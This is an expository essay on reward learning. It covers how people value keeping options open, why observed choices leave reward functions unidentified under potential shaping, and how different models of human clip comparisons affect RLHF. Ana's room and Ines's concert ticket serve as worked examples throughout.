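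The researchers therefore looked for two lotteries between which each participant was indifferent. They kept one lottery the same and changed the top prize in the other over ten choices. Participants then said, at a range of prices, whether they would choose between the two matched lotteries themselves or leave the choice to a stranger. Of 1,422 people, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to have the stranger choose. On average, those who wanted to choose would pay 14 percent of the lottery's value, and those who wanted the stranger to choose would pay 9 percent. Across all participants, the average was 5 percent in favour of choosing, and the median was less than 1 percent.

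Imprecise matching doesn't seem to explain this. Among participants who kept the choice and then made it, 49.3 percent took one lottery and 50.7 percent took the other. For the most consistent half of the sample, any remaining benefit from picking the better lottery was worth less than 1 percent. A Kreps-style wish for time to think doesn't seem to explain it either, because participants could take as long as they liked before deciding whether to delegate.

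The makeup of d is less clear. The average payment fell by half when a coin toss replaced the stranger, so part of d was about not letting another person decide. The rest may be a liking for choosing or just a dislike of leaving things to chance, and Freundt and colleagues say they can't separate the two with their experiment.

Some people would rather not have a choice. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) asked people to value menus of different sizes. On average, they valued a menu significantly less than its best item on its own. This contradicts Kreps, since anyone can ignore the other items, and is the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted freedom for its own sake. However, they valued menus more when the inferior items were better. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people either fear choosing badly or judge a menu roughly, as a whole. If Ana judged a menu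 by averaging its items, she would value the choice between a tenant worth 10 and one worth 4 at 7.

The two results may be compatible. Nobody could choose badly in the matched-lottery experiment, because both lotteries were equally good, whereas Le Lec and Tarroux's menus contained inferior items that people might pick. The same person can have different attitudes to different menus. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, expected these attitudes to depend on whether people could compare the items on offer, and found that they varied with people's preferences over those items. A learner therefore can't estimate C once for Ana and apply it to everything she does.

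### How a means can become an end

A person may start keeping options open for a practical reason and come to like doing so for its own sake. The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that persist after the need that produced them is gone. In one of his examples, a sailor comes to love the sea while earning a living from it. Years later he is a wealthy banker with no practical need to go to sea, but he longs for it as much as ever.

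Ana could change in the same way. After years of keeping the room available for her mother, she may feel uneasy about settling on any use for it, even when her mother no longer needs it. A learner that had correctly attributed her early choices to option value would then be wrong to explain her later ones the same way.

People can also pursue a means without coming to care about it. In *Medium Maximization*, Christopher Hsee, Fang Yu and colleagues (2003) offered people a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream or a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. A second group could earn 60 points for the short task or 100 for the long one, then exchange 60 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. The points had no other use and most people preferred vanilla, but adding the points made many more people choose the longer task.

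These people probably used the larger number as a quick but misleading guide to the better reward. It's unlikely that they came to value points for their own sake in a few minutes. The people who got 100 points did extra work and often ended up with an ice cream they liked less, whereas the banker wants the sea and would enjoy going back to it.

### Should a helper honour a love of options?

One reason to honour this preference is that most of what people value began as a means to something else. If an attachment to the sea counts even though it began with a wage, an attachment to open choices should count too. Many philosophers have also treated freedom as part of a good life. John Stuart Mill called liberty one of the elements of well-being, and Sen's fasting example relies on the same idea. On this view, a helper who closes off Ana's options because she would never have used them has taken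 something from her, even if she ends up with the same tenant and the same rent.

The case for correcting a preference for open options is that keeping them open is often a habit that is no longer useful. The people in the door game were there to earn money, and nobody would advise them to use clicks to keep a door available when they could restore it for free. Someone who postpones every commitment may also lose things they care about more, such as a career or a marriage. If they wrongly think they are being prudent, helping them means pointing out the mistake.

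We can reasonably go by what a person would want after seeing the trade-offs clearly, and this gives different answers in these cases. If people learned that 100 points would bring them the ice cream they liked less, they would presumably go back to the shorter task. The banker knows that he doesn't need the sea, and he still misses it. The door game is harder to place. Players kept rescuing doors even after practice, and even when every switch had a visible price. They may have disliked seeing a door vanish, or they may never have worked out how little the door was worth.

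An assistant that chooses for Ana may leave her slightly worse off or slightly better off. Suppose two tenants would each pay 4 for the year and suit her equally well, and her assistant signs one without asking. If the percentages carry over to tenants, she loses about 0.56 if she is like the people who paid to choose between matched lotteries, and gains about 0.36 if she is like those who paid to avoid choosing. She receives the same rent in both cases, so the assistant can't use it to infer which kind of person she is.

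## Can behaviour in one setting show which motive is at work?

Suppose Ana's assistant had an unlimited record of her choices, covering every situation that could come up with the room, and also knew the odds and how much weight she gives to the future. It could predict her choices very well as long as her situation stayed the same, but it still couldn't tell how much she values an empty room for the pleasure it gives her now and how much for what it may be good for later.

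### What choices reveal

Let Q(s, a) be the total value of doing a in state s, which is the reward now plus the discounted value expected afterwards. In the standard model, people choose better actions more often, and the chance of each action is proportional to e raised to the power Q(s, a). Comparing how often a person picks two actions then gives

log [ P(a | s) / P(a′ | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

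As Rawat and Rust explain, choices reveal only these differences. If Ana keeps the room empty about 73 percent of the time and lets it otherwise, keeping it empty is worth 1 more to her than letting it. She would choose the same way whether the two totals were 9 and 8 or 109 and 108.

Now take any function h that gives each state a number, and replace the reward r with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

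The new reward pays people in advance for reaching a state with a high h, and takes the payment back once they act there. The value of being in state s falls from V(s) to V(s) − h(s), so the new total for an action is

r_h(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ V(s′) − h(s′) ] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The terms in h(s′) cancel, so every action in s loses the same amount, h(s). The differences in value between actions stay the same, and someone with the reward r_h therefore behaves exactly like someone with the reward r.

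This change to the reward is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to give learning programs hints without changing what they should learn to do. In economics, John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that choices over time don't determine the reward without further assumptions.

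Ana's case shows what this does and doesn't rule out. If she just likes the room empty, she will leave it empty next year too, whereas if she is waiting for news, she will house her mother or find a tenant. So a patient observer could tell these two accounts apart. But let h be 4.5 for a room that is still empty next year, and 0 for every other state. This gives a third account of her:

| Reward for | Waiting for news | Third account |
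|---|---|---|
| Leaving the room empty this year | 0 | 4.5 |
| Housing her mother next year, if she needs it | 14 | 9.5 |
| Letting the empty room next year | 4 | −0.5 |
| Leaving it empty again next year | 0 | −4.5 |

The Ana in the right-hand column enjoys the empty room this year, and she makes the same choices as the Ana in the left-hand column. Her preferences are hard to believe, because everything she could do with the room next year is worse by exactly the amount she enjoyed this year. But no choice she makes in this setting would rule them out.

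Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour leaves one unknown in the reward function for each state. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. They also proved that for any value function an observer picks, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour.

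At one extreme, the observer can set h equal to the value function. The reward then becomes Q(s, a) − V(s), which in this model is the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses a. For Ana, that is about −0.3 for keeping the room and −1.3 for letting it. With this reward, every state has a value of zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use this fact in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show that fitting a person's choice probabilities is itself a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The reward fits the person's choices perfectly, but it describes someone who never has a reason to think ahead, because it has absorbed all the instrumental value.

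### A ticket from a dishonest seller

Suppose Ines can buy a concert ticket for 2. The concert is one step later and is worth 10 to her, and her discount factor is 0.9, so buying the ticket and going is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Now let h be 9 when she holds a ticket and 0 otherwise:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket | −2 | −2 + 0.9 × 9 = 6.1 |
| Going to the concert | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
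| Staying at home with a ticket | 0 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Total from buying and going | 7 | 6.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 7 |

In the right-hand column, Ines seems to love buying tickets and to care little for music.

This mistake does no harm while Ines's situation stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) showed that when people choose as the standard model assumes, every reward function that fits their choices has the same best plans in that setting. An assistant that bought tickets for Ines only from honest sellers could use either column.

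Then a dishonest seller takes her money and sends nothing. Her true payoff is −2, but a learner that has stored one number for each state and action still assigns buying a value of 6.1, so it would direct her to the same seller again.

This seems to contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. But they wrote the reward for the state that actually comes next:

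r(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

In this form, buying earns 6.1 if the ticket arrives and −2 if it doesn't, which is right in both cases. The learner that stored a single number had averaged h over the states that buying used to lead to, so its estimate of Ines's tastes also reflected how honest the sellers had been.

Both versions fail when the discount factor changes. With a discount factor of γ, the true value of buying the ticket and going is −2 + 10γ, but its value under the shaped reward is 6.1 + γ. These agree only when γ is 0.9. If Ines became so impatient that γ fell to 0.1, buying the ticket would be a bad choice, with a value of −1, but the learner would still value it at 6.2.

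It might seem that a learner should therefore always write rewards for the actual next state. The trouble is that potential shaping isn't the only thing its data leave open. Skalse and colleagues describe a second kind of ambiguity, S′-redistribution (S′ stands for the next state), in which the rewards for different outcomes of an action change while their average stays the same. Suppose nine tickets in ten arrive, and buying costs Ines 2 on average. Her choices fit all of these accounts equally well:

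| If the ticket arrives | If it doesn't | Average when 9 in 10 arrive | Average when half arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | −20 | −2 | −10 |
| −3 | 7 | −2 | 2 |

In the last row, Ines enjoys it when a seller cheats her. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the odds of an action's outcomes change, you can choose any average reward for that action and find a reward function that produces it and still fits the old behaviour. This second ambiguity disappears if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action, but in a world without chance every potential h remains possible.

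An observer learns even less if they see only which actions are best and not how often the person picks the others. Many reward functions share the same best actions but rank inferior plans differently.

### Assumptions that force an answer

In practice, researchers get a single answer by adding assumptions, four of which are common. Each works when it is true, but a false one can lead researchers to conclude that Ana likes empty rooms when she has other reasons for waiting.

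If the learner knows the reward for one action in every state, it has the one number per state that it was missing. Economists call that action the anchor action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero and never comes back. That assumption is believable, since someone who has stopped reading a story presumably gets nothing more out of it.

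Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", though, because a wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose an economist studies Ana and correctly sets the reward for letting the room at 4 a year. For the case where her mother needs the room, he instead anchors on the reward for housing her, which he sets at zero because her mother would pay no rent. The value of having the room free next year then falls from 9 to ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Ana still prefers to keep the room empty by 9 to 8, so the economist has to infer that she gets a pleasure of 7 from the empty room this year. If her mother then finds a home elsewhere, he will predict that Ana keeps leaving the room empty, when she would let it at once.

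When Ng and Russell first posed the problem, they assumed that rewards depend only on the state. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) used the same assumption in a method that learns a reward and a potential separately, so that the potential can account for future value instead of the reward. They proved that if the outcome of every action is certain and the true reward depends only on the state, the method recovers that reward up to a constant. In one test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A program trained with a reward learned by this method found a new way to crawl, while one trained by an older method failed completely.

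But many rewards come from actions. Suppose a learner describes Ines's life with only two states, having a ticket and not having one. Going to the concert and staying at home both leave her without a ticket, so a reward that depends only on the state can't capture her enjoyment of the music. The learner can explain her purchase only by assigning a reward of about 7.8 to holding a ticket (since 0.9 × 7.8 is about 7). That reward wouldn't explain why she then goes to the concert, which might alert a careful researcher to the problem.

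Economists often assume that people know the true odds, which they call rational expectations. Suppose the real chance that Ana's mother will need the room is 0.1, but Ana thinks it is 0.5. At the real odds, keeping the room is worth 5 and letting it is worth 8. Ana acts as though keeping it were worth 9, so a learner that assumes she knows the real odds has to add a pleasure of 4 from keeping the room empty. An assistant with that reward function would help her keep it empty, when it would help her more by telling her that her mother probably won't need it.

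Researchers who already know a person's goal can instead infer the person's beliefs from their behaviour. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in a study that Rawat and Rust describe, assumed that professional tennis players get a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it, and inferred from the players' serves what they believed about their chances. This works because a server's goal is not in doubt, whereas Ana's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

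Ana gives both years equal weight. If the learner instead assumes a fixed discount factor of one half for next year, it calculates that keeping the room is worth 4.5 to her and letting it is worth 4 + 2 = 6. To explain why she prefers keeping it by 1, the learner has to add a pleasure of 2.5 to the value of keeping it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learned reward is not guaranteed to lead to good plans, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. The same is true if the learner is wrong about how likely each outcome of an action is.

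For example, suppose h is 9,000 when Ines holds a ticket. Buying then earns 8,098, going to the concert earns −8,990, and the total at a discount factor of 0.9 is still 7. At 0.91 the total falls to about −83, even though the ticket's true value to her has risen slightly. This is a worst case, and few learning methods would arrive at such large numbers. But the behaviour itself does not rule out this error, so only a method that favours some reward functions over others can guard against it.

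### When the learner misjudges how people plan

Skalse and Abate found that a learner using the standard model can be wrong about how random a person's choices are and still rank that person's plans correctly. They did not find the same for mistakes about how the person plans.

The most obvious mistake of this kind is to assume too short a horizon. A learner that assumes Ana looks no further than the end of this year compares the rent of 4 with whatever she gets from an empty room now. It has to set the value of the empty room at 5, when the true figure is 0. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat people as short-sighted in this way. One leading method, maximum causal entropy, is an exception. According to Rawat and Rust, it solves the same long-range planning problem as the economists' models.

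A learner can also get the horizon right but overlook that people learn. Jonas plans to eat out twice. His usual restaurant is worth 6 to him each time. A new one is equally likely to be worth 10 every time or 0 every time, and he will find out which on his first visit. If he tries the new place first, he gets 5 on average from that meal. He can then go back if it was good and return to his usual place if it wasn't, so the second meal is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 on average. The total is 13, compared with 12 for going to his usual restaurant twice, so he tries the new one.

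A learner that leaves out what Jonas finds out will value his plan at only 5 + 6 = 11 and must attribute the missing 2 to a fondness for the new restaurant. But half the time he never goes back, which the learner must then attribute to a sudden change in his tastes. Rawat and Rust point out that to avoid this, a model has to treat a person's current beliefs as part of the state. This is difficult because an observer can see where Jonas eats but not what he expects.

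People may also plan around their own weaknesses. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a woman who wants to eat at a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and she knows she would give in once she got close to it, so she takes a longer route to have fewer options. A learner that assumes people stick to their plans might infer that she enjoys the walk. If the longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was shut.

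Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together. In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a café on the third. A program that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The program by Evans and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that the person really preferred the café, and three meals seem too few to justify much more confidence.

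### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. The explanation in which Ines gains 8,098 from buying a ticket and loses 8,990 at the concert seems absurd partly because it is needlessly complicated. If simple explanations tend to be true, a learner that selects them might find people's real goals without special assumptions about psychology.

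Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) argued against this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They considered a learner that knows neither what a person wants nor how well the person pursues it. It has to split the person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each split by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

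Take the shortest program that reproduces everything Ana does. Any split has to reproduce her behaviour as well, so it can't be much shorter than that program. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn the program into any of these accounts:

- Ana always does what she likes best at that moment, and she likes whatever she does.
- Ana wants nothing, and follows a fixed set of habits.
- Ana wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always chooses the worst action.

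All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. The true account also has to specify where her planning goes wrong, so it will probably be longer. A learner that picks the simplest account will therefore probably not pick the true one, and may well pick the first, which is close to the log-probability reward from earlier in this section. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the learner needs assumptions about people that it can't infer from their behaviour.

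One might reply that real goals explain many things at once. If Ana cares about her mother, that accounts for the empty room, the weekly phone calls and the holidays she doesn't take. A learner that had to store a separate list of likings for each situation would need a much longer program. This is a good objection to a learner that stores such lists, but it doesn't defeat the argument. The shortest program for all of Ana's behaviour may well contain something like her concern for her mother, and the same few lines would still turn it into the story of a woman who likes whatever she does. For the same reason, observing her in more settings doesn't solve this problem, although it can settle the choice of h when the learner already knows how she plans. (Her concern for her mother would still be somewhere in the program, so a learner that examined how the program worked, and not just how long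 it was, might find it.)

A better reply is to accept the conclusion and ask how much we need to assume. Evans and colleagues had already built a learner that considers only a few kinds of planner, all resembling real people. These planners can have false beliefs, give in to temptation or make random mistakes, but they can't want the opposite of everything they choose. In an experiment with 120 people, the researchers also showed one group earlier trips on which the woman had gone to the café, then asked them to rate explanations of her detour around the doughnut shop. This group rated avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation, ahead of a liking for the walk. So people seem to share enough assumptions about each other to reach similar answers, and a learner could borrow those assumptions. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong assumptions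 about human planning can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the assumptions become more accurate.

This reply is enough to rule out the strangest accounts, such as the one in which Ines gains 6.1 by handing over money, but it is less help with ordinary ones. Let h be about 1.1 when she holds a ticket. Buying one is then a loss of 1 instead of 2, because she enjoys looking forward to the concert. The concert is worth 8.9, a little less than before, and if she stays at home with the ticket she loses 1.1, because she hates to waste it. Many people are like that, and this Ines would buy tickets exactly as often as one who cares only about the music.

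## What do systems trained on human comparisons learn?

Ines's purchases show which actions she prefers, but not why. If she compares short recordings of events instead, she can also judge how things turned out. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that this extra information may let a learner separate goals from beliefs with weaker assumptions than it would need from watching actions alone. Whether it does depends on what people mean when they say one recording is better than another.

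### The standard method

Paul Christiano and colleagues made the usual method popular in 2017. As the first section explained, the learner assumes that people tend to pick the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in it. It then looks for the reward function with the lowest loss, which is the average over all comparisons of

−log(probability the learner gave to the clip the person chose)

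A learner has a loss of 0.693 if it always assigns 50 percent probability to the clip the person chose, and 0.105 if it always assigns 90 percent.

### Three ways to judge a clip

Researchers have proposed two main alternatives to partial return. In the formulas below, each sum runs over the steps in the clip, V is the value of a state and Q is the total value of an action:

Partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

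Regret = Σ [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(end)

Regret measures how much worse each action was than the best one available, and people who judge by it prefer the clip with less regret. Some papers reverse its sign and call it cumulative advantage. In bootstrapped return, V(end) is the reward the person expects after the clip ends, and that expectation may be wrong.

If nothing is left to chance, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, and regret becomes

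Regret = V(start) − [ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(end) ]

So regret also takes into account how good the situation was at the start. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with a car that is speeding towards a wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 100, a scrape costs 5 and needless braking costs 1, and that a car in no danger has a value of 0:

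| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe car speeds at a wall, and the clip ends just before the crash | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| A car already heading for the wall gets away with a scrape | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| A car on an open road brakes for no reason | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The partial return model ranks the car that is about to crash highest, the regret model ranks the skilful escape highest, and the bootstrapped return model ranks the needless braking highest.

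The models also make different predictions when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win w or lose 10, and refusing it brings 0. Someone who judges by partial return prefers a clip of a win to a clip of a refusal, and a refusal to a loss. Without mistakes, their choices would be the same whether w was 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10. The learner therefore has to rely on how often people pick the worse clip to distinguish the two cases. Someone who judges by regret would prefer the gamble when w is 11 and the refusal when w is 9, whether the gamble won or lost.

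### How value comes to look like reward

Marklund and colleagues proved what happens when a person judges by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return. In their setting, rewards depend only on the state, each clip shows one step, and both clips in a pair start from the same state.

Ana's choice between a year with the room empty and a year with a tenant fits this setting. The empty-room state has a reward of 0 and a value of 9, and the tenant state has a reward of 4 and a value of 8.

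Write s for the state in which both clips start, x and y for the states they lead to, and r̂ for the reward the learner ends up with. The proof has five steps:

1. The person picks the clip that leads to x with probability σ( r(s) + V(x) − r(s) − V(y) ), which is σ( V(x) − V(y) ).
2. The learner predicts σ( r̂(s) + r̂(x) − r̂(s) − r̂(y) ), which is σ( r̂(x) − r̂(y) ).
3. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predictions match the person's real probabilities for every pair. Setting r̂ equal to V achieves this, so any other reward function with the lowest loss must match them too.
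4. The function σ never gives the same probability for two different numbers, so r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y).
5. If a chain of such comparisons links every state to every other, adding up the differences along the chain shows that r̂ equals V plus a constant.

For Ana, the learned reward for a year with an empty room is therefore 1 higher than for a year with a tenant, when it should be 4 lower. More data wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited amount.

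The learner would do better with clips of the following year. If her mother needs the room, the learner would correctly learn that housing her mother is worth 10 more than letting the room. Nothing comes after that year in the example, so value and reward are the same.

The proof doesn't require V to be accurate, so the learned reward will also contain any mistake Ana makes about the odds.

The learner has to count the reward of the state in which a clip ends. Otherwise, both clips in a pair would have the same total reward, and the learner would predict 50 percent for every pair. Attaching rewards to actions instead of states doesn't solve the problem. If the outcome of each action is certain, the same reasoning shows that the learned reward for an action is its total value, Q, plus an unknown number that depends on the starting state.

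With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, and the mixture can depend on which pairs people see. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5. If a clip of the first action ends in a state with a value of 1, and a clip of the second ends in one with a value of −1, people will choose the first clip about 82 percent of the time. A learner trained on this pair often enough will assign the higher reward to the first action.

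Some evidence of this comes from practice. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their learned rewards anticipated later rewards. Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) had people compare clips of Atari games, and Marklund and colleagues report that the reward functions learned from those comparisons often gave reward before the points were scored.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return mistakes the advantage of each action, Q − V, for its reward. Ana's best action, keeping the room, gets a reward of 0, and letting the room gets −1.

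Knox and colleagues showed in a later paper (2024) that this mistake leaves the best plans unchanged. The reason is potential shaping. If the outcome of each action is certain and future rewards count fully, the advantage is

r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

The advantage is the true reward shaped with V as the potential. But when the learner had only an approximation of the advantage, programs that maximized this approximation did badly in a set of tasks that could end. Every best action should earn exactly 0, so even a small error could make looping look better than finishing.

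The result also depends on people having true beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. If this person judges clips by regret, they prefer those in which the robot moves left at the edge. The learner then gives a high reward to walking into a wall.

### How do real people compare clips?

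To find out which model describes people best, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van drives on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move costs 1, or 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Participants learned these amounts and practised driving, then compared pairs of clips that were usually three moves long. After removing 93 people who failed comprehension or attention checks, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

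Partial return predicted these choices with a loss of 0.620, and regret did better with 0.573. Neither is very accurate, since a learner would score 0.573 if it always gave about 56 percent probability to the clip the person chose. The researchers had picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference might be smaller for ordinary clips.

They then let the data decide how much weight to give to each part of the regret formula, which lowered the loss to 0.548:

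| | Value at the start | Rewards in the clip | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to real people | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave almost as much weight to where a clip ended as to what happened in it, which is evidence against the standard method. They gave about half as much weight to where it started, so their judgments fell roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return. Earlier work by Mark Ho and colleagues (2015) also points towards regret. They found that people who train a program with rewards and punishments often signal how good an action was compared with the best one.

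The researchers next learned rewards from the comparisons. In the first batch, both clips in a pair had the same number of moves before the end, so adding the same amount to every reward did not change the predictions of partial return. But it could greatly change the van's best plan. If each move earned a dollar instead of costing one, the van would do best to keep driving forever. With this batch alone, the learner that assumed partial return produced worse driving than random moves.

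Adding pairs in which one clip ended early fixed this. With about 180 comparisons or more, both learners then led to nearly perfect driving, although the one that assumed regret needed fewer comparisons and usually did slightly better. This result is consistent with the theorem because the learned reward consisted of only six numbers, for features such as coins, sheep and brick, and so could not represent the value of being close to the destination. A more flexible reward function could have learned that value as reward.

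### Can people judge the way the learner assumes?

If the learner's model doesn't fit people, another approach is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They showed some people the partial return or regret of each clip, taught others to work out one of these quantities themselves, and only changed the question for a third group.

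The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each model, first for people the researchers didn't try to influence and then for people they did:

| What the researchers did | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity on screen | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Taught people to use it in the same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Taught people to use it, then switched to a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
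| Changed only the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points. This is encouraging because the standard method requires people to judge by partial return. If Ana judged only the year in each clip, the learner would correctly find that a year with a tenant earns 4 more than a year with an empty room.

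However, more agreement didn't always lead to better learned rewards. After people learned to judge by partial return in the same game, their answers produced worse rewards than untrained people's answers did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty partial return has with adding a constant to every reward. They conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their results include this exception. In the other three experiments, the rewards learned with partial return did improve.

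People also seemed to find partial return unnatural. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had learned it in the same game rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned regret. The groups had only nine or ten people each, except in the on-screen experiment. In the experiment that changed only the question, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants for failing checks. Everyone had also learned the game's payoffs in dollars, whereas Ana would have to separate her pleasure in a quiet room from her concern for her mother, which may be harder than ignoring a van's next few moves.

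### When the clips are chatbot replies

Companies that train language models usually ask people to compare replies to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most of this training treats a reply as a single step, which largely removes the differences between preference models. They expect their methods to matter more when people judge longer exchanges.

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot what to do with her room. One reply recommends a letting agency, and another asks when she will hear from her mother. She prefers the question because she expects it to lead to better advice. A system trained on her choice then gives a high reward to asking questions, although she values the question only for the advice it leads to.

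If the chatbot picks each reply separately, this does no harm, since the learned reward already includes the later benefit. But if training adds up rewards over a whole conversation, it counts the benefit twice, once when the chatbot asks the question and again when the chatbot gives the advice.

A person's choice between two replies can also be a means to something else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it better norms.

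### Learning reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the learner assume bootstrapped return and fit a reward function r and a value function V together. The learner doesn't need to know what the person believes, because V can take whatever form fits the person's answers.

They justify this with two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function ranks whole futures, including uncertain ones, in the same way as the person.
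- **Alignment.** The person has some picture of how events continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future that begins with it.

Given these axioms, they prove that some pair of functions r and V reproduces all of the person's preferences between clips. In every such pair, r ranks whole futures correctly, even if the person is wrong about what will happen next, because those mistakes affect only V.

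The one restriction is that the person must believe that what happens in a clip can't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Someone who expects a cleared forest to stay cleared forever doesn't believe this, and such permanent losses were the original reason for studying option value. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding imaginary states and actions can accommodate some cases that violate the alignment axiom, but they don't discuss permanent losses.

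They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. The true reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One person knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other thought that it could leave the grid on one side and come back on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all four corners. The two people often disagreed when comparing random three-step clips, but the learner recovered the same reward from both.

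It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1. That is accurate enough to be sure of the goal, since giving the top reward to any other square would make the error at least 0.2. But 15,000 comparisons is a lot for 25 squares. Each person in the delivery study supplied about 36 usable comparisons, so collecting that many at the same rate would take more than 400 people.

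Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in value outweighed differences in reward. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because V(end) then cancels. For example, Ana could compare a year with the room empty to a year with a tenant who then leaves. The room is free next year in both clips, so her answer depends only on the rewards of 0 and 4.

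Marklund and Van Roy also worked out when each learner would find a reward that ranks plans correctly, given unlimited data:

| How people judge | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

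Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but in the row for regret with true beliefs, a learner that assumes partial or bootstrapped return can still mistake the advantage for the reward. As with Ines's ticket, a reward with the value mixed in can rank plans correctly in one setting and fail in another.

### Where a liking can still hide

Fitting V separately doesn't always keep it out of the reward. Take any potential h, add h(next state) − h(s) to the reward at each step, and subtract h from the value function. The new bootstrapped return of a clip is

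Σ r + h(end) − h(start) + V(end) − h(end) = Σ r + V(end) − h(start)

If both clips start in the same state, h(start) cancels and no comparison changes. So the third account of Ana from the previous section, in which she enjoys the empty room this year, fits her comparisons as well as the truth does. Under that account, keeping the room empty earns a reward of 4.5 this year and has a value of 4.5 afterwards.

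This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that rewards don't depend on the next state and that the person compares clips from every starting state with every possible outcome. Real data can lack some of these comparisons. For example, chatbot replies to one prompt share a starting point, as did the clips in most of the experiments on influencing people. And if an action always leads to the same next state, a reward that depends only on the state and the action can hide h as well as one that depends on the next state. In the 5 by 5 grid, the learner avoided this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state.

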